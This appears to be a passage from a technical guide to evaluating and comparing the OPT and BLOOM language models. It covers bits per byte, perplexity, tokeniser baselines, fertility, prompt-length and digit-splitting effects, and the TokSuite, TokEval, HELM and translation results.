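| BPB | 1,000 bytes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity per word | 170 words | 18.9 | 16.8 |
| Perplexity in A's token space | 250 tokens | 7.4 | 6.8 |

On a single text, BPB, perplexity per word and converted perplexity always rank models in the same order, since each rises with the total loss, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. Words are a poor unit for Chinese or Japanese, which are written without spaces between words. BPB works for any text, but it cannot be compared across languages, because the usual encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic one and three for a Hindi one. A model with a lower BPB in Hindi than in English may therefore not be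 better at Hindi.

Ordinary perplexity allows a fair comparison between two models when their tokenisers split the test text into the same number of tokens. The OPT and BLOOM tokenisers did so on BigScience's sample of English, so perplexity and bits per byte would rank the two models the same way on that text. Researchers should count the tokens in their own test text before comparing perplexities.

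### Two details of the calculation

Both models accept at most 2,048 tokens, so longer documents must be split. The usual method cuts them into pieces that do not overlap, and the model processes each piece without the preceding text, which makes the first tokens harder to predict. Biderman and colleagues note that this favours models with longer inputs, because they need fewer pieces. Evaluators can instead overlap the pieces and score only the new tokens in each one, but this takes more computation, and lm-eval does not do it.

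Two models with the same limit in tokens can still differ in how much text they can process at once. At Model A's rate, 2,048 tokens cover about 8,200 bytes, and at Model B's rate about 10,200. A 100,000-byte document must be split into 13 pieces for A but only 10 for B, which gives B a small advantage unrelated to how well it predicts. The researcher can remove this advantage by cutting the document at the same places for both models, into pieces short enough for either.

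The total loss is also incomplete, because the standard calculation counts only the token sequence that the tokeniser produces. A model could write "house" as one token or as "hou" and "se", and the true probability of the word is the sum over every such spelling. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, cite evidence that the difference is typically below 0.5%. That is too small to matter for most comparisons, but it would matter if two models' BPB differed by less.

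### Untrained models do not tie

Many papers, including one by Biderman and colleagues, describe bits per byte (BPB) as independent of the tokeniser, but Magnusson and colleagues wrote that dividing by bytes only partly corrects for different vocabularies. They considered it better to give every model the same vocabulary, which would require retraining OPT and BLOOM.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, went further and argued that BPB fails the same test as loss per token. Under their test, a metric that is neutral between tokenisers would give the same score to all models that have learned nothing.

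An untrained model gives roughly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. Each token then costs log₂ of the vocabulary size, in bits:

BPB of an untrained model = tokens per byte × log₂(vocabulary size)

Suppose Model A has GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and Model B has BLOOM's 250,680. Before training, if each model assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, A's loss is 15.62 bits on each of its 250 tokens, or 3.90 BPB. B's loss is 17.94 bits on each of its 200 tokens, or 3.59 BPB. B scores better by 0.31 BPB although neither model has been trained.

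Schaeffer and Koyejo measured how this starting score changes with vocabulary size. They trained a byte-level tokeniser on 10 GB of English web text, kept adding merges until it had about 1.05 million tokens, and counted the tokens it produced on separate text at every size along the way. At 256 tokens, one for each byte value, the starting score is exactly 8 BPB. It falls as the vocabulary grows, reaches its lowest point near 24,000 and then rises again. They repeated the procedure on other kinds of text:

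| Text | Vocabulary with the lowest starting BPB | Lowest BPB | BPB at the largest vocabulary tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Programming code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Hindi (tested up to 262,144) | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Chinese | None found | 3.21 | 3.21 |

How the vocabulary is built matters as well as its size. The SuperBPE tokeniser can merge common phrases into single tokens. On English text, with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, an untrained model using SuperBPE scores 0.88 bits per byte lower than one using ordinary byte pair encoding.

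Untrained models differ in this way because a tokeniser's vocabulary already reflects the text used to build it. The string " the", with its leading space, is four bytes long and takes 32 bits to encode when each byte is a separate token. In GPT-2's vocabulary it is a single token and takes 15.6 bits, while a rare string of the same length that is split into three tokens takes 46.9. So even when every token has equal probability, the model and tokeniser together assign higher probability to common strings than to rare ones. A tokeniser that cut text into blocks of k bytes would reflect nothing about the text, and its untrained models would score 8 BPB for every k.

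OPT and BLOOM's real tokenisers give a different result from the invented example on English. If both produce the same number of tokens, as they did on BigScience's sample, BLOOM's larger vocabulary only adds to the cost of each one, and its starting BPB is about 15% higher than OPT's. Schaeffer and Koyejo give the condition for the larger vocabulary to start ahead:

tokens with the larger vocabulary / tokens with the smaller < log(smaller vocabulary) / log(larger vocabulary)

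For these two vocabularies the right-hand side is 0.87, so BLOOM starts with an advantage only if its tokeniser produces at least 13% fewer tokens than GPT-2's. This is much more likely in Arabic or Hindi than in English.

These starting scores do not show how much of a gap between trained models comes from the tokeniser. Much of BLOOM's vocabulary is for other languages, and a trained model soon learns that those tokens are very unlikely in the middle of an English sentence. Training can also overcome a large initial disadvantage. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read raw bytes with models that have a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An untrained byte model starts at 8 BPB, while one with the larger vocabulary starts below 4 on English web text. After training, the byte models had the lower BPB when the number of parameters was equal, but not when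 training compute was equal.

### What each metric gives up

Schaeffer and Koyejo then asked whether a better metric could fix the problem, and proved that none can have all of these properties:

- *Truth scores best.* With the tokeniser fixed, a model whose predictions match the true distribution of the text gets a better expected score than any other.
- *Same predictions, same score.* Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenisers cut it.
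- *Untrained models tie.* Models that have learned nothing get the same score with every tokeniser.

The proof uses two untrained models, X and Y, whose tokenisers lead them to different predictions, and assumes that the text is distributed as X predicts. A third model, Z, uses X's tokeniser but gives every text the same probability as Y does. X matches the true distribution and Z does not, so X must score better than Z. Z makes the same predictions as Y, so they must score the same. X therefore scores better than Y, and the untrained models do not tie.

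The proof covers texts of one fixed length in bytes. It also assumes that for any set of predictions, some model can reproduce them, which a network of a given size may not be able to do. A metric could give the untrained models equal scores only by relying on one of these restrictions, which isn't practical.

| Metric | Truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie | Suitable use |
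|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token, perplexity | Yes | No | No | Comparing models that share a tokeniser |
| BPB | Yes | Yes | No | Finding which model and tokeniser together predict a text better |
| BPB minus the untrained model's BPB | Yes | No | Yes | Finding how far each model has moved from its start |
| Unigram-normalised loss | Yes | No | Yes, if "untrained" means knowing only token frequencies | Finding how much a model adds to token frequencies |

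In the invented example, subtracting the starting score reverses the ranking again. Model A improved by 3.18 BPB, from 3.90 to 0.72, and Model B by 2.90, from 3.59 to 0.69. A has therefore learned more since it started, although B predicts the text better. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons should make clear whether it is measuring improvement or final performance.

The *unigram-normalised loss* in the last row subtracts the loss of a model that predicts each token only from how common it is. Tao and colleagues used it in 2024 to study which vocabulary size is best, and defended it by showing that it correlated at 0.989 with bits per character, which is closely related to BPB. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that model size confounded this correlation, because the models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters and larger models do better on both metrics. Once they subtracted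 the average for each model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. The best vocabulary size also depended on the metric. Bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, for every model size, while the unigram-normalised loss was lowest between 10,240 and 48,128.

BPB is still the best single measure for comparing OPT and BLOOM on a text. The model that predicts the text better gets the better score, and models that predict it equally well get equal scores. Anyone who uses BLOOM also uses its tokeniser, so any advantage the tokeniser gives is a real one for the user. A BPB gap becomes misleading when a researcher treats it as evidence about the network alone, or about the training data. A paper that draws such conclusions should also report each tokeniser's starting BPB on the same text, which can be calculated from just the token count and vocabulary size, without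 running either model.

### Whether BPB predicts task scores

HELM found little evidence, across model families, that models with a lower BPB do better on tasks. It measured BPB on the Pile, on tweets, and on the International Corpus of English, which collects English from several countries. OPT-175B and BLOOM were consistently among the five models with the lowest BPB, along with OPT-66B, GPT-NeoX and GPT-J. HELM's ten most accurate models all had at least 50 billion parameters, and they included neither GPT-NeoX nor GPT-J, which has 6 billion. The most accurate model, text-davinci-002, was not among the five with the lowest BPB.

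The HELM team concluded that bits per byte on the Pile predicted accuracy poorly, and noted that only some of the models had trained on the Pile. Instruction tuning may also have weakened the link, since it teaches a model to carry out requests rather than continue ordinary web pages.

Text prediction is a much better guide to a model's other abilities within one family than across families, as Xia and colleagues found with the OPT checkpoints. Those models share a tokeniser and a corpus, so a lower perplexity could only come from size or further training, which improve most abilities together.

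Changing only the training corpus is enough to weaken the link between perplexity and task accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on different corpora, with the same tokeniser and settings, and ranked them by perplexity on 16 collections of text and by accuracy on eight tasks. The two rankings agreed closely for some pairs of collection and task and were nearly opposite for others. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the rank correlation was 0.94 with one collection and −0.83 with another. No collection's ranking agreed closely with the rankings for all eight tasks. But six models are very few, and their task rankings were unstable, with a correlation of only 0.51 between one checkpoint and the next.

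Schaeffer and Koyejo tested the effect of the tokeniser in the same way. They used TokEval, a set of models that share a network design and training documents but have different tokenisers. They measured each model's BPB on the text of four benchmarks, counting each problem together with its reference answer, and compared it with the model's score on that benchmark. A negative correlation means that models with a lower BPB scored higher, which is what one would hope for:

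| Benchmark | Correlation between BPB and score |
|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair | +0.02 |
| MBPP, short Python programs | −0.22 |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | −0.28 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | −0.30 |

Even the strongest of these four correlations accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. However, the models were all similar in size and ability, so their scores varied little, and part of that variation was noise. When the developer of TokEval trained the same model twice, the scores on some tasks differed by almost as much as they did between tokenisers. Schaeffer and Koyejo estimated that, with that much noise, even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.5 on MBPP and 0.9 on BLiMP. Noise does not fully explain the weak correlations, because all four are less than half of the possible maximum, and the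 weakest is on BLiMP, which has the least noisy scores.

Tomasz Limisiewicz, who also studies tokenisers, objected that researchers should measure BPB on held-out text from the training mixture, not on the benchmark itself. On TokEval's held-out text, models with a lower BPB tended to score higher on GSM8K, with a rank correlation of −0.65. But Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the direction of the correlation depended on the text. Models with a higher BPB on multilingual text scored slightly higher on BLiMP and MBPP. They also argued that if BPB on a mixture of web text predicts maths scores better than BPB on the maths problems does, the web-text BPB must reflect something other than how well the model handles maths.

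This is a good reason not to treat BPB as a measure of ability, but it can still serve as an early signal. A developer choosing a tokeniser might reasonably rely on a correlation of −0.65 without knowing its cause, as long as it holds for the tasks that matter to the project. A researcher comparing two finished models, such as OPT and BLOOM, can run the tasks instead.

### Where the bits go

BPB and accuracy come apart partly because a model can save bits on an answer without becoming more likely to choose it. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct answer into three parts:

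cost of the correct answer = format term + decision term + rendering term

The loss on a reference answer is the sum of three terms, each the negative logarithm of a probability. The *format term* uses the probability that the model gives one of the permitted answers instead of some other text. The *decision term* uses the probability that it chooses the right answer, given that it gives a permitted one. The *rendering term* uses the probability that it words that answer exactly as the reference does, given that it chose the right one. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options, so the format term does not affect it.

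Suppose a question has four options and the first is correct. Two invented models give the options these probabilities, and the rest of each model's probability goes to other text:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four options | 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.08, 0.10, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Total probability of the options | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Format term | 4.64 bits | 2.32 bits |
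| Decision term | 1.00 bit | 1.32 bits |
| Total cost of the correct answer | 5.64 bits | 3.64 bits |
| Option chosen | First (right) | Second (wrong) |

Model D would have the lower BPB on this question because it better predicts what kind of answer should come next, but Model C gets the question right. The rendering term is zero for both because each option has only one wording. It matters when many texts would count as correct. For example, thousands of different Python programs can pass the same tests, and BPB on a reference program includes the bits needed to predict that program's variable names.

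Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models on the letter of the answer to MMLU's four-option questions. Bits per byte (BPB) ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 depending on the vocabulary, but accuracy was 22.95% for every vocabulary. The models always picked the first option, which was correct 22.95% of the time.

They used 49 trained models from TokEval and TokSuite, two sets built to vary the tokeniser. They scored each of four benchmarks both by the letter and by the full text of the answer, which made 16 comparisons across the two sets. In all 16, the format term accounted for more than half of the change in BPB from one tokeniser to another. The decision term's share was highest, at 46%, for the answer texts of HellaSwag in TokEval. HellaSwag is unusual because people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model that is better at predicting human writing is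 directly better at choosing the correct ending.

A researcher comparing OPT and BLOOM on a multiple-choice test can calculate the decision term from the same log-likelihoods used for accuracy. The term changes smoothly, while accuracy jumps from wrong to right, so it can reveal small differences between models that accuracy misses. It also excludes the loss from predicting the answer format, which may differ between the two families for reasons unrelated to the question.

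### Averages over different kinds of text

A single BPB or perplexity figure can hide large differences between kinds of text. Magnusson and colleagues built the Paloma benchmark to show these differences. It contains 546 categories of English text and code from 16 sources, including newspaper articles, academic papers, forums and programming languages. One of their models, trained only on filtered web pages, had a perplexity of 391,171 on one set of academic papers, which contained a great deal of typesetting code, and 14 on another. An average over all the papers would have been almost no help in judging how the model handles academic English.

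Common tokens also dominate the average. In Pythia's 7-billion-parameter model, about 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss. That model had lower perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter version on every source, but the smaller model still predicted some tokens better, from 8.5% of them on text from large websites to 32.1% on tweets. Two models with equal BPB may therefore differ considerably in what they predict well.

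Paloma comes with five rules for a fair comparison. Anyone comparing OPT and BLOOM can follow two of them by taking a large enough sample of each kind of text and feeding documents to both models in the same way. They cannot follow the other three, which require removing the test text from the training data, training both models on documents in the same order and using the same vocabulary. Magnusson and colleagues ask researchers to report any rule they could not follow as a limitation.

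HELM used BPB to compare dialects, using tweets that had been sorted automatically by location and census data into African American English and English typical of White Americans. OPT-175B scored 1.506 BPB on the White-aligned tweets and 2.114, or 40% higher, on the African American ones. OPT therefore predicts African American English much less well, and a product built on it might serve speakers of that dialect worse. BPB alone cannot establish this, for the same reasons that it does not reliably predict task scores.

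Magnusson and colleagues found an error in how HELM loaded these tweets, which turned emojis into strings of hexadecimal codes. They corrected it in Paloma's copy of the tweets. The error could have distorted the size of the gap, since it would have affected one group more if that group's tweets contained more emojis. It could have widened or narrowed the gap, because the codes are unnatural text, which may be harder to predict, but follow a regular pattern, which may make them easier to predict.

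The tokeniser may also cause part of the gap. GPT-2's tokeniser learned its vocabulary from web pages and may split unfamiliar spellings into more pieces, which raises the starting BPB before the network has learned anything. Counting tokens per byte on both groups of tweets would test this. If the African American tweets need 10% more tokens per byte, their starting BPB is also 10% higher. Repeating the count with BLOOM's tokeniser, then running both models on the corrected tweets, would show whether the two families differ in how they treat the dialects.

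## How the tokeniser affects prompts, tasks and languages

A tokeniser can change a model's accuracy on a task, even though accuracy is not calculated per token or per byte. It determines how much text fits in the prompt, how numbers are split into tokens, and how many tokens the model must predict to write a word. OPT uses GPT-2's tokeniser, which splits English into about as many tokens as BLOOM's does, so most of these effects appear in other languages, in numbers and in code.

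### Tokens per word

A tokeniser's *fertility* is the average number of tokens it produces per word. The minimum is 1, when every word is a single token. Le Scao and colleagues compared BLOOM's fertility in six languages with that of a tokeniser built for each language alone:

| Language | Single-language tokeniser | BLOOM's tokeniser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.30 | 1.17 | −10% |
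| English (GPT-2's) | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0% |
| Spanish | 1.12 | 1.16 | +4% |
| Chinese | 1.50 | 1.58 | +5% |
| Hindi | 1.07 | 1.18 | +10% |
| Arabic | 1.16 | 1.34 | +16% |

The BLOOM paper gives the gap in fertility (tokens per word) between BLOOM's tokeniser and the Arabic one as 13%, because the team divided by BLOOM's fertility instead of the Arabic tokeniser's. BLOOM's tokeniser produced fewer tokens per word than the French one, probably because the French one has a much smaller vocabulary.

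OPT's tokeniser appears only in the English row. For other languages, the best counts come from Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*. They ran 14 tokenisers, including GPT-2's and BLOOM's, on 10,000 samples from Flores, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. The last two columns divide the models' 2,048-token limit by the fertility:

| Language | GPT-2's (OPT) | BLOOM's | Words that fit, OPT | Words that fit, BLOOM |
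|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1,575 | 1,563 |
| Italian | 1.99 | 1.75 | 1,029 | 1,170 |
| Turkish | 3.20 | 2.71 | 640 | 756 |
| Chinese | 3.54 | 1.16 | 579 | 1,766 |
| Farsi | 4.91 | 2.01 | 417 | 1,019 |

Of the four languages other than English, only Chinese is in BLOOM's training corpus. BLOOM's tokeniser still needs far fewer tokens than GPT-2's for Farsi, probably because Farsi uses a form of the Arabic script and the corpus includes Arabic and Urdu.

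Figures for fertility, the average number of tokens per word, are not comparable between papers. GPT-2's tokeniser has a fertility of 1.15 on BigScience's English sample and 1.30 on the Flores sentences, because the texts differ and the rules for what counts as a word may differ too. The problem is worse in Chinese, where software has to decide where each word ends. BLOOM's Chinese fertility is 1.58 in one paper and 1.16 in the other.

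Altıntaş and colleagues also list how the tokenisers cut particular strings:

| Text | GPT-2's | BLOOM's |
|---|---|---|
| Google's | Google + 's | Google + 's |
| d'Italia ("of Italy") | d + ' + It + alia | d' + Italia |
| dell'Italia ("of Italy") | d + ell + ' + It + alia | d + ell + ' + Italia |
| saatteki (Turkish, "in the hour") | sa + at + te + ki | sa + atte + ki |
| H2SO4 | H + 2 + SO + 4 | H2 + SO4 |

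To write "Italia", OPT has to predict two tokens correctly and BLOOM only one.

### How many examples fit

The 2,048-token limit affects few-shot tests. If each question and its answer together take 100 words, a prompt with five solved examples before the question is 600 words long. In Farsi, BLOOM's tokeniser would turn it into about 1,200 tokens, which fits. GPT-2's tokeniser, which OPT uses, would produce about 2,950, so OPT would have room for only three examples and the question.

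Test software usually shortens a prompt that is too long by dropping some examples or cutting off the beginning. The run finishes without an error, and the results table lists both models as "five-shot" although one received fewer examples. A researcher should count the tokens in every prompt with both tokenisers before running anything, and either choose a number of examples that fits both models or report how many prompts the software shortened.

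In HELM's English tests, BLOOM used about 684 tokens per query and OPT about 717. The 5% difference is only a rough guide to how the tokenisers compare, because token counts can also depend on how much text each model generates and how many examples fit in the prompt.

Code can also take up more of OPT's token limit than of BLOOM's. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, GPT-2's tokeniser, which OPT uses, gives each space in a run its own token. BLOOM's can use one token for several spaces. Python uses indentation to mark a program's structure, so a prompt with several long, deeply indented programs might fit within BLOOM's limit but not OPT's.

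### Numbers

GPT-2's tokeniser separates digits from letters, and its merging procedure then determines which strings of digits become tokens. BLOOM's tokeniser does not separate them, so it can have a token such as "H2". Le Scao and colleagues left out special rules for digits because such rules caused problems in Arabic and code.

Neither tokeniser therefore splits numbers consistently. A common year may be a single token, while another four-digit number is two or three. This makes arithmetic harder to learn, because a token's value depends on where it falls in the number. Some newer tokenisers group digits in threes from the left, so 1337 becomes "133" and "7", and "133" stands for 1,330. Grouping from the right gives "1" and "337", which matches how people write thousands and keeps each group's place value the same in numbers of any length.

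*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites a study in which changing only how the tokeniser splits digits changed accuracy on arithmetic by about 20%. A gap between OPT and BLOOM on arithmetic could therefore come partly from their tokenisers. One way to check is to rerun the test with a space between all the digits, so that both models get one digit at a time. If the gap shrinks, the difference in splitting probably contributed to it. Both models' scores may fall in this test, because numbers are rarely written this way.

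### Spaces at the end of a prompt

In both tokenisers, the space before a word normally belongs to the same token as the word. After "The capital of France is", the expected next token is " Paris", with its space. If the prompt ends with a space, that space becomes a separate token, and the model must continue with "Paris" without a space. This token sequence is rare in ordinary text, so the model is likely to give the right answer a much lower probability.

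In tests that score given answers, EleutherAI's lm-eval moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. This doesn't work when the model generates its own answer, because there is no answer text to move the space to. Meister handled this with *token healing*, which removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate from there, requiring the new text to start with the removed token's characters. A team writing its own test code should at least strip the final space from every prompt.

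### Long answers and rare tokens

An answer that is one token in BLOOM's vocabulary may be two in GPT-2's. On multiple-choice tests scored by log-likelihood, this can change a model's answer. In an experiment that Meister cites, the probability a model gave a string was up to 17 times as high when the string was a single token in the vocabulary as when it was written as two. That is a difference of up to 2.8 in log-likelihood, whereas "yes" beat "no" by only 0.7 in the earlier example of a yes-or-no question.

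Suppose an Italian question offers "Italia" and another country as answers. OPT's tokeniser splits "Italia" into two tokens, so the model's choice may depend on whether the other country's name is a single token. To test this, a researcher can count each option's tokens under both tokenisers and check whether either model favours options with fewer tokens.

One drawback of a large vocabulary is that a model learns little about tokens that rarely appear in training. An early version of BLOOM's tokeniser had whole web addresses as tokens, because some documents in the sample used to train it repeated them many times. BigScience removed duplicate lines from the sample and retrained the tokeniser. The final vocabulary includes 200 entries that the team reserved for later use.

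### TokSuite: 14 tokenisers, one model

Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokeniser's effect by training the same model 14 times, each time with a different existing tokeniser. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary. All of them had the same design and were trained for the same number of steps on the same documents in the same order. Measured in tokens, the training data was 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Tokens shared by several vocabularies also had the same starting values in every model that used them.

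Each model processed 100 billion tokens, which is 264 GB of text with GPT-2's tokeniser and 438 GB with BLOOM's. The model with BLOOM's tokeniser therefore processed two-thirds more text for about the same amount of computation.

The researchers then wrote 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", and had native speakers translate them into the other four languages. They added small sets on arithmetic and science. They also made altered versions of the questions, with typing errors, missing accents, unusual spacing and other changes that alter the tokens but leave the meaning intact. The lower rows show the share of its original accuracy that each model lost on the altered questions:

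| | GPT-2's tokeniser | BLOOM's tokeniser | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original questions | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy, original Turkish questions | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Loss, all alterations | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Loss, accent marks (not English) | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Loss, typing errors and other noise (English) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss, scientific notation and diagrams | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

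The two tokenisers did about equally well overall, although one model was trained on much more text. The Turkish gap is about three of the 40 questions asked in each language. The largest difference is on scientific notation. BLOOM's tokeniser keeps "H2" and "SO4" whole, which may help, but the experiment did not test this.

TokenMonster had the smallest average loss from alterations (0.17), although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes from English text alone. But its model had the lowest accuracy on the original questions (0.76), so the tokeniser least affected by alterations is not necessarily the best overall.

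These tests measure how well models handle messy input more than they measure ability, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most of the models could answer. The losses changed little with size, at 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 for models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all using Llama 3.2's tokeniser, so a larger model would probably not solve the problem.

### TokEval: tokenisers built for the experiment

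Existing tokenisers differ in several ways at once, so TokSuite cannot show which feature matters. Meister trained 44 new tokenisers with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, varying the algorithm, the rules that split text before merging starts, and the mixture of training text. The paper also includes two existing tokenisers, for a total of 46. Schaeffer and Koyejo used 85 tokenisers from the larger collection of released models in the tests of bits per byte described earlier.

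In the standard set-up, all the models have the same 24-layer network and 1.27 billion parameters. One group was trained mostly on ordinary text and the other on equal parts of maths and code. Meister's main aim was to find out whether measurements of a tokeniser that need little compute and no model can predict how good a model trained with it will be.

The tokeniser measurements were more closely related to how well models predict text than to their accuracy on tasks. The strongest link was between how evenly a tokeniser uses its vocabulary and how well the model predicts text in its training languages. More even use went with lower bits per byte, meaning better prediction (rank correlation −0.80). Only one of the 14 measurements, how often token boundaries line up with the parts of a program, was significantly related to scores on MBPP, a test of short Python programs. Its correlation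 was 0.61, and Meister attributed even this to how the tokenisers handle line breaks.

A misleading result from the same experiments shows that even a controlled suite can contain confounds. Tokenisers that cut numbers into threes from the right were associated with worse scores on BLiMP, a test of English grammar (correlation −0.51), though there is no obvious reason why cutting numbers well should harm grammar. Meister traced the pattern to five tokenisers built with an algorithm called Unigram, which all cut numbers badly by this measure but had some of the best BLiMP scores, between 0.824 and 0.841. Two tokenisers that cut numbers perfectly scored 0.813 and 0.816, in the middle of the range. The algorithm probably explains the correlation, which was no longer significant after removing just one of the five Unigram tokenisers.

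Schaeffer and Koyejo put the spread in TokEval's task scores between tokenisers at only 1.2 to 2.4 times the spread between repeated runs. A single pair of models trained with different tokenisers is therefore weak evidence about which tokeniser is better.

### Predicting large models from small ones

Training even a medium-sized model for each candidate tokeniser takes a lot of computing time. Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, tested whether models with 350 million parameters could predict which tokeniser would work best at 2.7 billion. They trained models of both sizes on the same English-centred web text with six tokenisers, including GPT-2's. A small model took about 85% less computing time than a large one.

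BLOOM's tokeniser was not among the six. The closest to it was Aya 23's, which is also multilingual and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The first two rows below are average percentages on multiple-choice tests. The others are automatic quality scores after the team had trained the models further on each task:

| | GPT-2's, 350M | Aya 23's, 350M | GPT-2's, 2.7B | Aya 23's, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
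| Reasoning, 4 tests | 49.0 | 49.2 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| Knowledge, 2 tests | 28.8 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| English summaries (higher is better) | 37.0 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 42.8 |
| Translation out of English (lower is better) | 16.9 | 9.3 | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| Translation into English (lower is better) | 12.1 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

The choice between these two tokenisers made almost no difference to the English tasks. At the larger model size, average reasoning scores for all six tokenisers were between 54.7 and 56.3. But GPT-2's tokeniser was the worst of the six for translation at both sizes. When translating out of English, the 350-million-parameter model with Aya 23's tokeniser beat the 2.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's.

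The small models predicted the ranking of the large ones very well for translation (rank correlation 0.87), but not for multiple-choice tests (0.33) or summaries (−0.07). This is probably because the differences on those two tasks were too small to give a stable ranking.

These results make it unlikely that the tokeniser explains a large gap between OPT and BLOOM on ordinary English tasks. They also suggest that OPT would be at a disadvantage in translation even if Meta had trained it on more languages. One caution is that Aya 23's larger vocabulary gave its models more parameters, 3.2 billion against 2.7 billion at the larger size. Another is that the translation tests covered Czech, German, Russian and Chinese, and only Chinese is in BLOOM's training corpus, so BLOOM's tokeniser might have helped less.

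The tokeniser seems to matter little on average in larger models too. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares new vocabularies with an existing one of about 152,000 tokens in models of 1.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger models are close in size to OPT-6.7B and BLOOM-7.1B. Average scores on 11 tasks were similar, although the new vocabularies compressed text better. At 1.8 billion parameters, the new vocabulary did better on some tasks, such as HellaSwag, and worse on others.

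### Metrics that have their own tokeniser

Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE and translations with BLEU, which both measure overlap with a text written by a person. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring units that the two texts share. BLEU counts shared runs of one to four units and gives a score from 0 to 100. Both need a rule for cutting text into units, which is separate from the model's own tokeniser.

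The rule a metric uses to split text into words can favour some languages over others. The usual English set-up of Google's ROUGE software keeps only the letters a to z and the digits. It would reduce the French word "été" to "t" and delete all the text of an Arabic summary, so even a perfect one would score zero. Splitting text at spaces fails for Chinese, because a whole clause would count as one unit and almost never match the reference exactly.

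Smaller units also make partial matches possible. If a translation has "d'Italia" where the reference has "dell'Italia", a metric that compares whole words finds no match, but one that separates out "Italia" does. This matters most in languages such as Turkish, which express a lot through word endings.

Le Scao and colleagues replaced ROUGE's English tokenisation rule with a multilingual tokeniser built from the Flores sentences. For BLEU, they used the same kind of multilingual tokeniser on the Flores translations and the standard rule on the other datasets. They applied these rules to every model's output, so the choice did not favour BLOOM directly. But scores on Flores are not comparable with scores on the other datasets. Scores from papers that used different rules are not comparable either, so a paper should name the rule beside the score.

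### Summaries in nine languages

BigScience compared BLOOM with OPT-175B on WikiLingua, a collection of how-to articles with summaries. Each model was given one solved example, then summarised an article in the article's own language. The nine languages were Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese. BLOOM scored higher than OPT, and Le Scao and colleagues suspected that BLOOM's multilingual training was the reason. Larger BLOOM models also did better than smaller ones. When the researchers read the summaries, they found many were better than their ROUGE-2 scores suggested.

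Multilingual training is very likely the main cause of BLOOM's lead, but prompt length may have contributed. A one-example prompt contains two articles and a summary. OPT's limit allows only about 400 words of Farsi, and Arabic uses nearly the same alphabet. OPT may therefore have fitted only part of the Arabic text, while BLOOM could process all of it. Running both models on only the articles that fit OPT's limit would show how much of BLOOM's lead remains.

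### Translation under one prompt

Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, gave the same translation prompts to BLOOM and OPT-66B, a smaller model than OPT-175B. Each prompt named the source language, gave the sentence, then added an equals sign and the name of the target language.

BLEU penalises the extra text when a model runs past the end of a translation, as BLOOM often did. Bawden and Yvon therefore scored the outputs twice, once in full and once after cutting off everything that followed the first translation. These are the BLEU scores with one solved example in the prompt:

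| Test | BLOOM, full output | OPT-66B, full output | BLOOM, first translation | OPT-66B, first translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores, French to English | 45.6 | 16.7 | 47.2 | 39.8 |
| Flores, English to French | 45.0 | 24.4 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Flores, Hindi to English | 35.1 | 0.5 | 35.1 | 0.5 |
| Flores, English to Hindi | 27.2 | 0.1 | 29.5 | 0.1 |
| Dialogues, French to English | 12.1 | 12.1 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
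| Dialogues, English to French | 5.7 | 15.5 | 37.6 | 20.7 |

Cutting the output changed the comparison. On Flores sentences translated from French to English, BLOOM's lead fell from 29 points to 7, so most of the original gap came from OPT not stopping. On dialogues translated from English to French, OPT led by 10 points on the full outputs but trailed by 17 after the cut. Anyone who compares generated text from base models should choose a rule for ending the output before looking at the scores and apply it to both models.

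BLOOM did not win every comparison. With no solved example, OPT scored 36.8 on the French-to-English dialogues after the cut, and BLOOM 22.9.

The table also shows that OPT is much better at translating from French than into it. On Flores, it was 7 points behind BLOOM when translating into English and 21 points behind when translating into French. This is expected of a model trained mostly on English, with a little French from web pages. In Hindi, OPT scored close to zero in both directions. The test cannot separate the two likely causes, the lack of Hindi in OPT's training data and a tokeniser designed for English.

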